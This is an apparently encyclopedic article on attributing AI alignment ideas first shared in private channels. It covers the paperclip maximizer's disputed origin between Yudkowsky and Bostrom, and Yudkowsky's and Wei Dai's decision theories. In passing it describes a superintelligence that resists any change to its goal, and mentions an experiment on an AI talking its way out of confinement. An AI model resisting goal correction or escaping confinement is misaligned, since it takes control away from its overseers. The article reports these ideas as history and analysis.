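# Credit for AI alignment ideas first shared in private documents, comments and conversations

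## How alignment ideas circulate before publication, and what credit can mean

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, including systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. The stated aim of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting selected authors to submit in 2026, is to address the difficulties of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. The field has been small for most of its history, and researchers first share much of their thinking with colleagues in drafts, comments, messages and conversation. Some of these ideas reach the public months or years later, under someone else's name or no name, and readers then have trouble finding out whose they were.

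Credit for an idea can mean priority or attribution. Priority is having had the idea first or having published it first, which may be true of different people. Attribution is saying publicly whose idea it is. An idea is in private circulation while some people know it through drafts, comments or conversation but no public text contains it. This period ends with the first public statement, which is the earliest dated text that contains the idea and is open to anyone. Independent discovery is when two people reach the same idea and neither learned it from the other. If the earlier version was private, outsiders may be unable to distinguish independent discovery from borrowing.

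### Why so much of the work is informal

Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, which are slow compared with daily conversation. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for full papers on alignment at its 2026 conference and scheduled final decisions for 8 November, fourteen weeks later.

Slowness is probably the smaller obstacle. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the journal's managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, argue that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers anywhere. They add that a machine learning conference is unlikely to accept a careful conceptual paper that doesn't improve a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Preprint servers (public archives of papers that referees have not yet checked) and online forums avoid both problems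 but give readers little assurance of quality. The most important forums here are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked public discussion sites where much alignment work first appears.

The new journal may narrow this gap, but it is unlikely to publish ideas at their earliest stage. Its organisers planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, and they want conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". When a reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, one organiser replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Someone who has noticed a problem but cannot yet state it precisely will still have to take it to a colleague or a forum.

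Some researchers keep work private because they fear what others would do with it. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a LessWrong post, describes findings that would help safety researchers but would equally help anyone trying to build more capable systems faster. The author knew of no infrastructure for sharing such work, only informal networks of people passing around Google Docs. Newcomers without trusted contacts cannot easily join these networks. The author suggested a central archive with graded access to about a dozen people in the field, but found nobody eager to run it.

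### The private channels and the record each leaves

Shared drafts leave the fullest record of any of these channels. In the LessWrong question *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, Wei Dai observed that drafts on AI safety often attract ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never write in public. Only people the author invites can see the draft or its comments.

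A Google Doc has a version history, a series of dated snapshots showing who changed the text and how. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, only people with permission to edit a document can open its history. Google sometimes merges unnamed versions, and the owner can permanently delete them. Suppose that in March a colleague who can comment but not edit suggests a change that rescues the argument, and the owner publishes in June. The snapshots from before and after the suggestion would be good evidence of what the colleague contributed, but the colleague cannot open them, and the owner can delete them.

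Comments are a weaker record than the text, because Google lets users edit, resolve and delete them. An edited comment carries no sign that anyone changed it, as Online Tech Tips' *Add and Resolve Comments in Google Docs* points out, and deleting a comment also removes all the replies beneath it. A resolved comment disappears from the page but stays in the comment history, where users can reopen it, as GCFGlobal's *Google Docs* explains. A comment thread therefore survives if nobody deletes it, but a later reader cannot be sure that each comment still reads as it was first written. Much of what commenters write also stays in the comments, because, as Dai noted, authors leave out points they disagree with or have no room for.

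Commenters occasionally publish their comments on private drafts. In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, a critic of OpenAI published private comments on a draft by its chief executive, Sam Altman, next to the draft passages and the final text. Some draft passages are missing because Altman asked for redactions and the critic, who did not want to spread someone's old private draft across the internet, agreed. Commenters can publish their own comments, but these may make little sense without the draft, which belongs to someone else.

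Email leaves dated copies with everyone who took part, and a sender cannot alter another person's copy, so it is good evidence if somebody kept the message and is willing to show it. Chat is less dependable. Slack, a workplace messaging service, deletes messages on its free plan after 90 days or a year, as the workspace's owner chooses. If two researchers worked out an idea on a free workspace in September 2025, their exchange no longer existed there by October 2026. Paid plans keep messages by default, but owners can schedule automatic deletion, keep messages without tracking edits or deletions, and let members choose how long private conversations last. Once Slack has deleted a message under these settings, nobody can recover it.

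Workshops often leave a dated programme and perhaps some slides, which record who spoke and on what subject. They don't record who said what in the discussion afterwards, and participants may not be free to disclose it if the organisers adopt the Chatham House Rule. Under this rule, which originated at the London policy institute Chatham House, participants may use what they learn but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. The rule is meant to let people speak frankly, but it also means that a participant who hears a good argument may build a paper on it and may not say who made it.

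The only records of a conversation are people's memories and any notes they write afterwards. David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher, complains in *Idea economics* that once you have told people your idea, they can always claim to have had it already. Sometimes the claim will be true, and without a dated note on either side nobody can tell. Krueger approves of a friend's habit of sending a few dozen colleagues a "heads-up" document about a new project, because it creates interest. It also means that those colleagues could later say when they first heard of the project.

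An idea rarely stays in one document, comment thread or conversation. *The problem with Google Docs*, an essay by one of the creators of the software behind Google Docs, says that the program lets people edit a document together but does nothing to organise the conversation around it. The essay partly blames this separation for how hard it is to find good information on fast-moving subjects such as AI. The separation also makes credit hard to trace. A problem may come up over lunch, its solution in a comment and the name for both in a chat, and there may be no one who saw all three.

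### The contributions that one idea can contain

"Who had the idea?" usually assumes a single act. At least six are worth separating:

1. Noticing the problem: seeing that something is wrong or unexplained.
2. Stating the idea: putting the explanation or proposal into words another person can repeat.
3. Naming it: supplying the term by which people later refer to it.
4. Making it precise: giving a definition, a proof or a worked-out argument.
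5. Testing it: finding out by experiment whether it holds.
6. Making it known: explaining it to people who would not otherwise have met it.

In an invented example, Ana remarks over lunch that an AI assistant gives oddly vague answers to hard questions. Ben, who was at the table, later comments on Dora's draft that this may come from training on user ratings, because users seldom mark a vague answer as wrong and so training rewards vagueness. Chen calls the effect "fogging" in a group chat. Dora trains two versions of a model, one with ratings and one without, and finds the effect only in the first.

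Suppose Ana notices a problem, Ben states the idea, Chen names it and Dora tests it. If Dora publishes alone, readers will cite her for all four contributions. She may never have heard of Ana, because Ben did not say where the thought began, and the message in which Chen named the idea may be gone within a year. The published record would then leave out Ana, Ben and Chen, even though nobody behaved badly.

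Knowing who did what does not settle how much credit each contribution deserves. *The Balto Togo theory of scientific development* takes its title from two sled dogs that helped carry diphtheria serum by relay to Nome, Alaska, in 1925. Balto led the last and easiest leg, which got the most press coverage, and was given a statue in New York. Togo led a team over the hardest ground and covered by far the most miles. The essay suggests that Alfred Wegener, whom popular accounts credit with continental drift, may have been a Balto. Others had the idea before him, others gathered the evidence, and the mechanism he guessed at was wrong.

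The essay also gives the opposite argument, which its author credits to a collaborator, Jasen Murray. Murray thinks the hard part is championing an unproven idea despite ridicule until other people look in the right place, and that formalising the theory once the evidence shows it is true is the easy last step. The author and Murray could agree on every date in the history of geology and still divide the credit differently. The same can happen with an alignment idea, so it helps to establish who contributed what before arguing about which contribution counted most.

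### The forms credit takes

Authorship is the most visible form of credit. It puts a person's name at the head of a work and gives them some responsibility for its contents, though formal rules differ on who qualifies. Readers can learn little from an author list alone about who had the idea. Krueger recalls assembling papers as a graduate student by running a first experiment and then finding people who would run another in exchange for authorship. One of the resulting papers, on memorisation in neural networks, had the longest author list at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. A contribution statement, a note in the paper describing what each author did, can partly solve this problem.

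A citation refers readers to a text they can look up, so it works only once the idea has been written up publicly. The Alignment Journal promises a permanent, citable version of each paper. It also requires authors to post a preprint under their own names before review, so the ideas in its papers should have been first made public no later than the preprint.

A writer can cite something still private as a personal communication, meaning a conversation, message or unpublished note that readers cannot look up. For instance, a commenter on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* supports a claim about how widespread a problem is by reporting that another AI safety researcher had "said to me in private communication" that he felt it too. The commenter does not name the researcher, so the researcher gets no credit and readers can only trust the report or ignore it. Naming the source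 is much better because readers then have someone to ask.

Acknowledgements can give blanket thanks or itemised credit. Blanket thanks list names without saying what each person contributed. For example, *An alignment journal coming soon* ends by thanking Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and David Duvenaud for support and feedback. This is courteous and normal, but readers can't tell whether one of the three proposed a central feature of the journal or corrected a typing error. Itemised credit ties a named person to a particular argument, term, example or result. The sled-dog essay does this for Murray in a single sentence, so a reader who doubts the argument knows whose it is.

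### Why credit matters, and the case against chasing it

Employers, funders and workshop hosts can only judge work they can see. A remark that saves someone else's paper builds a reputation only with the few people who have access to the document. Access to private channels also depends on reputation. One participant in the discussion of private Google Docs was anxious about commenting, for fear that a poor comment would mean no more invitations, and had got access to a couple of important drafts only after hearing about them by accident. Another thought that insiders could look for good public comments by outsiders and invite those people in, but someone replied that people generally don't do this.

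People can also go unrecognised for an idea when nobody has hidden their role. Krueger writes that he initiated the Statement on AI Risk, the 2023 declaration signed by many AI professors and company heads, by telling a couple of dozen acquaintances that he would probably circulate such a statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, took up the idea, shaped it and did most of the work. It named him on its website and in its press release, but he found that few people knew he had been involved. This is his own account, but it is generous to the Center, which makes it fair evidence that people can be formally credited and still not be remembered for their part.

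Apart from its effect on careers, credit helps readers evaluate arguments. Alignment arguments often concern systems that do not exist yet, so readers frequently have no experiment to check and must judge the reasoning itself. This is easier when they can question the person who first made the argument, who may know of an assumption that later versions dropped, or may have given up the argument years ago. If an argument circulates with no name attached, critics have nobody to put their objections to, and people who repeat it can say they were only passing it on.

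Concern for credit may also slow the sharing it is supposed to reward. A commenter on *The Balto Togo theory of scientific development* is mildly reluctant to talk about half-formed ideas, in case somebody else finishes them and takes the credit, and compares the effect to "heavy molasses poured all over a research community". The commenter usually shares the ideas anyway, and cites the mathematician William Thurston as an example. Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. In his next field he concentrated on publishing definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs, which left others room to earn credit. He said he could do this because he no longer felt a strong need to compete for credit himself.

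A junior researcher is not in that position. Krueger has heard secondhand of well-resourced teams openly threatening to take a junior colleague's idea and publish it first. He too wants ideas to move more freely, but he thinks people hold them back because they get so little credit for an idea unless they also carry it out. On that view, more reliable attribution would speed up sharing, whereas the commenter wants researchers to care less about credit. Both offer only personal experience, and they agree that people keep ideas to themselves when they expect to lose the credit by talking. Krueger would still not want anyone to score every act of help, because he suspects that a metric would crowd out the trust that makes colleagues helpful.

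## The paperclip maximizer: two claimants and an incomplete record

The paperclip maximizer is the standard thought experiment in AI alignment about a machine that destroys humanity without malice. The machine is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person at almost everything, and its only goal is to make paperclips. Some writers credit the example to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, who used it in a 2003 paper. Others credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who used it on a mailing list the same year. Yudkowsky thinks he was probably first, though nothing in the record suggests a quarrel between the two men. Bostrom does not claim in his paper to have invented the example, and he is a claimant mainly because other people have named him.

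### One thought experiment, two readings

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses paperclips twice, first to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. The resistance follows from an argument he gives later about friendly goals. An agent judges every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now. A paperclip maximizer would judge such a change to be bad because it would then make fewer paperclips.

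The second passage describes how such a superintelligence could come to exist. Well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities. Bostrom adds that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. The passage is usually read as a story about people specifying the wrong goal.

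Yudkowsky gives a different account in a podcast interview with the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, which MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). As he recalls, somebody had argued that people should not constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever those things create will be worthwhile. He answered that the AI might end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent acts to make that number as high as it can. In this version nobody asks for paperclips. The developers want something sensible but lack the technical means to put that goal into the machine and keep it there, so the machine ends up with a goal that is random from a human point of view.

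If every finished shape counts equally, smaller shapes give a higher total, because M grams of matter make M/m shapes of m grams each. A tonne of steel makes a million ordinary paperclips weighing a gram each. The same tonne makes 10<sup>24</sup> molecules weighing a billionth of a billionth of a gram each. An AI that cared only about the total would therefore make shapes far too small to hold paper.

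Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to explain how a highly intelligent AI could pursue something as pointless as making paperclips, which many people find hard to believe. In it, a powerful outsider offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources per paperclip. We would find very effective ways to make paperclips, and we would still grow food and do science along the way. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same strategies without the payment.

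He also complains that people distorted the story as they repeated it. In the popular version, somebody builds a paperclip factory and the AI running it takes over the universe. Yudkowsky objects that the first general AI will come from a research lab, and that people at Google are not stupid enough to tell it to make paperclips.

LessWrong's wiki describes the two readings in terms that came into use long after 2003: outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal, and inner alignment failure, in which the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they gave it. Bostrom's text does not clearly describe an outer failure. He never writes that anyone orders paperclips, and a mistake in designing a goal system could easily leave a machine with a goal nobody chose. But his remark about wishes fits the outer reading better, and so do the manufacturing facilities, which suggest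 ordinary paperclips.

Yudkowsky has also used the ordinary kind. *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, defines the agent's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, so ten paperclips that exist for a hundred seconds are worth a thousand units. This definition specifies what the agent wants but not how it came to want it, so it fits both readings equally well.

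### The dated texts

Much of the chronology in circulation comes from a LessWrong comment whose author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, research the question. According to the comment, the earliest confirmed public mention is a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Replying to someone who had apparently attributed various qualities to advanced AIs, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he had in mind had any of those qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example. In the same thread he cited AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a system that would be extremely effective, hostile and not sentient.

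The point of the quoted sentence is that a machine could be highly intelligent and have nothing else that people value in a mind. This is much closer to Bostrom's first passage than to the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2018. The sentence doesn't mention molecules or how the AI got its goal.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the second volume of a 2003 conference collection. According to the comment, which cites a library catalogue, the conference took place in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. The comment also reports that archived copies of Bostrom's homepage lack the paper on 29 July and include it on 5 August. Bostrom describes the web version as slightly revised but does not list the revisions. It seems unlikely that he added the paperclips in revision, because a copy at PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, has no note about revisions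 and contains both paperclip passages in the same words.

The comment also reports a search of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, whose archive holds 21,302 messages. The earliest discussion of paperclips it identifies there dates from June 2004, but there is at least one earlier mention. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, filed under February 2004, Yudkowsky mentions "making lots of paperclips" alongside creating a stable friendly AI, again without explanation. The message is too late to affect who was first, but it shows that the search missed a mention, which makes the failure to find any before March 2003 weaker evidence that there were none.

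The dates in the comment have unequal support elsewhere:

| Date | Event | Support apart from the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky's Extropians message | The archive's folder number agrees with the month; the exact day is unconfirmed |
| 28 July to 2 August 2003 | The conference | Bostrom gives only the year |
| 29 July to 5 August 2003 | Bostrom puts the paper online | Unconfirmed |
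| February 2018 | Yudkowsky's interview with Harris | MIRI dates its transcript 28 February 2018 |
| December 2018 | Yudkowsky restates his original meaning on Twitter | Date unconfirmed; the interview contains much the same account |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky offers $200 for an earlier message | Unconfirmed |

Another LessWrong user also gives 11 March, but took the date from the site's wiki, so the two accounts may well come from the same source.

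### What a first public statement proves

If the March date is right, Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public statement of the example. In that case, he had the example by that day, and anyone who read the list could have learned it from him afterwards. Bostrom may already have had it.

A mailing-list message reaches its readers on the day its author writes it, but a conference paper takes months because the author has to write it, submit it and wait for the event. On the comment's dates, Yudkowsky's message came 139 days before the conference opened. Suppose Bostrom drafted his paperclip passages in February, sent the paper to the organisers in April and presented it in July. He would then have written the example down before Yudkowsky did, and might have had the idea first, but a list of publication dates would show only that Yudkowsky published it first.

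Bostrom's reference list dates one of Yudkowsky's works to 2003, so he presumably finished the list that year. He could have completed the paper in either January or May, and he could have written the body of it even earlier.

Which statement counts as "first" also depends on what people have found. If someone found a message from 2001, it would replace the one from March 2003 as the earliest known. A private draft would not change which public statement came first, but it might be much better evidence of who had the idea. That evidence could be Bostrom's submission email, a dated early version of the paper, or a hash commitment, which is a short published code that lets an author prove later that a text already existed.

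### Yudkowsky's memory as evidence

Harris asked Yudkowsky whether Bostrom originated the thought experiment or took it from somebody else. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," then added, "It could still be Bostrom." He had asked somebody whether they remembered who it was, and that person had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began. Yudkowsky said that if it began there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

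The LessWrong comment lists the exchange as Yudkowsky claiming priority. It quotes the first sentence and the result of the search, but replaces the text between them, which includes his doubt, with an ellipsis. As MIRI records it, his claim was conditional, and the condition matters because a search of one list can't rule out an earlier mention in a conversation, a draft or a different list. The claim also came only partly from memory, since he was reporting what somebody else had found in an archive.

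There is some reason to trust his good faith. In the same interview he says that he follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in using the term "AI alignment". He also thinks Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal, and naming an idea is itself a contribution. Someone intent on getting credit would probably not give it to others so readily. But he was speaking fifteen years after the events, and people can be sincerely wrong about who said something first, particularly when they have told the story many times.

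His later statements are more specific. In December 2018, according to the comment, he wrote on Twitter that the original idea was a superintelligence with a seemingly random utility function whose "maximum utility per gram" happened to come from tiny structures resembling paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 for the original message in which he discussed losing control of an AI's utility function and described this outcome. He thought he had sent it to Extropians or SL4. Nothing in the comment indicates that anyone has found it.

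The March 2003 message does not fit this description. An earlier message may have contained the molecular version, which would explain Yudkowsky's casual tone in March, since regular readers of the list would already have known the example. Or he may have worked out the molecular version later, or first explained it in conversation, and come to remember it as part of the original message. The casual tone doesn't settle which explanation is right, because readers could understand a machine that makes endless paperclips without any background.

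Offering money for the message was sensible, because finding it would let other people check his memory against a text. It would show whether the molecular version came first, and the older the message was, the less likely it would be that Bostrom had already drafted the example for his 2003 paper when it was sent. If nobody finds it, we can conclude little, because the archives may be incomplete and searches can miss messages that are in them.

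### How the wiki changed its attribution

Most people look up an idea's origin on a reference page rather than in mailing-list archives, and LessWrong's page has given three different origins for the paperclip maximizer. The old page, *Paperclip maximizer*, states that Bostrom first described the idea in 2003. A later version replaced this with "First discussed in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)". The current page, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, reads "First mentioned by Yudkowsky on the extropian's mailing list".

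The order of entries in the revision list for the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* suggests that Raymond Arnold made both changes. The character counts are stronger evidence for the second change. The entry under his name records 73 characters added and 61 removed, which matches the total for the three replacements in the text. One of them removed Bostrom's name, and another replaced the conversations with Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

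The third replacement was in a historical note that Arnold had added in his earlier edit. The note originally gave inner alignment failure as the intended lesson, without qualification. The second edit changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. That edit was therefore more careful about Yudkowsky's intention, even as it gave him sole credit for the origin.

The revision list gives no dates for Arnold's edits and no reasons for changing the attribution. Another user made the last edit to the page on 5 April 2023, so both of Arnold's edits came earlier. The only evidence for the earliest date is *paperclip maximizer* (2022), an online bibliography entry that still quotes the wording about Bostrom. This evidence is weak because the compiler may have copied an old version. Arnold probably made the edits between 2022 and April 2023, a period that includes Yudkowsky's offer of $200.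 The offer may have prompted one of them, but nothing in the revision list connects the two.

The current sentence also creates a new problem by crediting the mailing-list message with the first mention of a "squiggle maximizer", which the page defines as an AI that maximises molecular squiggles. The only message anyone has produced is about paperclips. Unless the earlier message turns up, the page's 2003 date for the molecular version is based on what Yudkowsky remembered years later. The page also still quotes Bostrom's phrase about turning the earth and then space into paperclip manufacturing facilities, without his name beside it.

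A critic on LessWrong called the framing of these edits terrible. The critic accepted that "squiggle maximizer" might convey Yudkowsky's lesson better, but argued that the paperclip maximizer had taken on its own meaning, whatever its origin, and that editors should not remove it from the record. This is a fair point about attribution, because even if Yudkowsky said "paperclips" first, Bostrom published the account in which programmers make a mistake and a planet becomes a factory. Many people know that version, and readers should be able to find out where it comes from.

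Attribution was inconsistent well before the edits. In July 2011, Carl Shulman credited the paperclip scenario to Yudkowsky in the title of a LessWrong post, "Robopocalypse author cites Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario".

### Who could have learned it from whom

Bostrom could have learned the example from Yudkowsky. In March 1999 he joined an Extropians discussion of Yudkowsky's plans with the message *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Another participant could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms, and Bostrom asked why not. Four years later his paper cited Yudkowsky's writing on friendly AI and his experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, so he was plainly following Yudkowsky's work. But there is no evidence that he read the message of 11 March, or that he was still reading the list.

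The two citations are also weak evidence against borrowing, because Bostrom credited Yudkowsky where he used his ideas and had no obvious reason to make an exception for paperclips. But scholars often repeat a passing illustration without a citation, sometimes because they have forgotten where they heard it. If Bostrom did this, it would not be misconduct, and it would leave no trace in the paper.

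The LessWrong critic prefers the reverse explanation, that Yudkowsky got the example from Bostrom. Bostrom's passages read like someone introducing an idea, while Yudkowsky's message reads like a reference to something familiar. A simpler reason for the difference is that Bostrom was writing a paper for strangers and Yudkowsky was in the middle of an argument on a list he knew well. The dates are a bigger problem, because Yudkowsky wrote his message in March and Bostrom first presented the paper in July. Yudkowsky would have needed a draft or a conversation with Bostrom, and there is no record of either. According to the comment, Bostrom did take part in an online chat with members of SL4 in September 2003, but both texts were public by then.

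It is also possible that neither man learned it from the other. The LessWrong comment supports independent discovery by noting that the two used the same object to make different points. This would be better evidence if the difference were visible in 2003, but the March message and Bostrom's first passage make similar points and even share the verb "manufacture". The contrast comes mostly from what Yudkowsky said in 2018 and afterwards.

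The strength of the match as evidence of borrowing depends on how many writers would choose paperclips as an example of a pointless product. If one in fifty would, a figure invented for illustration, Bostrom had a 2 per cent chance of matching Yudkowsky by choosing independently. If he had taken the example from Yudkowsky, the match was certain. On these numbers the match favours borrowing over coincidence by fifty to one, before considering how likely borrowing was to begin with. One in five may be nearer the truth, because paperclips are cheap, dull and familiar to everyone who has worked in an office, and the ratio would then be only five to one. The calculation comes out the same if Yudkowsky was the borrower, so it can't be used to work out who borrowed from whom.

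The remaining possibility, from the wiki's second version, is that the example came up in conversation between them. That would explain why both were using it within a few months, why neither cited the other, and why Yudkowsky was unsure in 2018. But this explanation has the least documentary support. The wiki gave no source for the conversations, and Arnold himself removed the claim. If the two did talk, each could honestly remember the example as his own, and no archive search would show who said it first.

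Yudkowsky and Bostrom moved in the same small circle and chose the same object in the same year, so it seems somewhat more likely that one got the example from the other, directly or through other people on the same lists, than that they chose it by coincidence. The evidence does not show who got it from whom. An accurate reference page could credit Yudkowsky with the earliest known public mention, in March 2003, and Bostrom with the first known account in a published paper, later that year, and leave open who thought of it.

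## Timeless decision theory: credit for a theory not yet published

Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's theory of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. People on LessWrong were already arguing about it in 2009, before he had published a full account. In August that year, another contributor, Wei Dai, stopped waiting for one and published his own theory. Nobody seems to dispute who proposed which theory, so in that respect this case is simpler than that of the paperclip maximizer. The harder question is how much of a theory someone must publish before others can reasonably credit him with it.

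Decision theory asks how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. It matters to Yudkowsky partly because an AI able to rewrite its own program could also rewrite the way it makes decisions. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record shows you two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and lets you take either the opaque box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box, whose contents are fixed before you choose, holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

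Under causal decision theory, you pick the action with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so you take both. Under evidential decision theory, you take only the opaque box, because that is the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

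However, evidential reasoning seems to fail in other cases. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum offers some protection against the abscesses. An evidential reasoner avoids gum because chewing it would be evidence that he has the gene. Yudkowsky wanted a single theory on which people take one box and chew the gum.

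### A solution that readers had to guess at

In an early LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky called Newcomb's problem solved, apart from a couple of remaining difficulties. He said he had a general solution, which he tentatively called "timeless decision theory", but had not presented it because it would need a whole series of posts. He repeated a standing offer to write a PhD thesis on such problems if a university would accept it without requiring years of classes. One reader suggested publishing a book and applying for a doctorate based on it. Another asked for a short outline with keywords and no explanations. Yudkowsky replied that the material was too huge for that and recommended someone else's dissertation on the subject.

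On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky published a post on problems that his theory could not solve. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) followed on 13 August. Dai began by writing that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, and said he would try to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own.

Six days later Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). It opened with Dai asking why he hadn't mentioned earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of known calculations. Dai wrote that knowing this would have saved people a lot of time guessing. Yudkowsky then summarized the theory, including a one-sentence version. He described the post as a list of starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. He said a real explanation would take a small book,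 and he wasn't sure that writing one was the best use of his time.

A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* complained more bluntly that people kept referring to timeless decision theory as though it were something real, when as far as the commenter could see the material was unpublished. The commenter asked those who used the abbreviation "TDT", other than Yudkowsky, what exactly they thought they were talking about.

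This was a reasonable question. Anyone who mentioned the theory by name was giving Yudkowsky generous credit for a solution they could not yet check. If two people used the abbreviation for slightly different theories, they had no full text in which to discover that they disagreed. The delay also hurt readers. Dai's remark about wasted time suggests that several people had been trying to work out from hints what Yudkowsky could have told them in a paragraph.

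### What each theory tells an agent to do

Yudkowsky explains his central idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display can conclude that the Venusian one also shows 56,088, even though no signal has passed between the planets. The displays agree because both calculators carry out the same abstract computation, and an observer who had not worked out the product was uncertain only about the result of that computation.

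He applies the same reasoning to decisions. If a predictor works out what you will do by simulating you, you and the simulation are like the two calculators. His one-sentence version begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows this rule treats its choice as also settling what the simulation does, and therefore what is in the opaque box, so it takes only that box. The agent also chews the gum, because the gene is not a copy of its decision and does not depend on it.

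Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision-making program of an AI. The program, S, receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S inside it. S can then compare how the larger program would run if S returned Y on input X with how it would run if S returned some other output. If the larger program also contains a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S, S's choice also has consequences wherever that program runs.

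Since the AI may not know which program describes its universe, Dai gives it a list of programs that it cares about. Let E stand for one complete set of histories, with one history for each program on the list. For each possible output Y, the AI calculates

Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(E) × U(E),

where P<sub>Y</sub>(E) is the probability of those histories if S returns Y, and U(E) is how much the AI values them. The sum runs over all the possible sets of histories, and the AI returns the output with the highest total. Dai assigns the estimation of these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and says plainly that nobody knows how to build one.

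In both theories, an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of a computation wherever that computation occurs. The theories differ in how the agent uses its observations. An agent following Yudkowsky's original theory updates on them, ruling out the possibilities they contradict and then working out which choice is best in those that remain. Dai's agent keeps those possibilities and asks which response to its input would give the best results across all the programs it cares about, including those in which it would never have received that input. This is why his theory soon became known as updateless decision theory.

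### Counterfactual mugging

The difference is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, introduced on 19 March 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Omega now tells you that the coin landed heads and asks for the money.

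Dai modelled this as a short program in which the AI starts with $100 and values each dollar equally. If Omega predicts perfectly, the final balances are:

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent following Dai's theory pays. It has seen heads, but it still takes into account the program in which the coin lands tails, because Omega's prediction in that program depends on whether the agent pays after seeing heads.

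Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Let p be the chance that Omega predicts payment if the agent's policy is to pay, and r the chance if its policy is to refuse. The expected balances are $50 + $5,000p for paying and $100 + $5,000r for refusing. Paying is better whenever p is larger than r by more than 0.01, so Omega's prediction needs to depend only slightly on the agent's real policy.

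An agent following the original timeless theory refuses to pay. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Timeless Decision Theory* explains that the agent updates on its observations before it calculates expected utility. Once it sees heads, it ignores the tails branch and compares a balance of $0 with one of $100. It understands that its choice determines Omega's prediction, but the prediction only affects its winnings in the tails branch, which it no longer counts. This doesn't happen in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the prediction determines the contents of a box in front of the agent.

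Yudkowsky can't easily defend refusing, as many people would, by saying that the coin has already landed and paying gains nothing. He criticises causal decision theory because an agent that used it, and expected to meet Newcomb's problem, would want to replace it, which he calls reflective inconsistency. An agent that expected to play Omega's game would likewise want to become one that pays, because it would be about $4,950 better off on average. Dai had therefore found a way to pass a test that Yudkowsky himself considered important, so Dai's theory counts as more than a restatement of Yudkowsky's.

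### Dividing the credit for the 2009 theories

Within a week of Dai's post, Yudkowsky acknowledged this in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, writing that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems "with their updateless decision theory". The name was therefore already in use, though Dai had not used it in the post. It is unclear who coined it.

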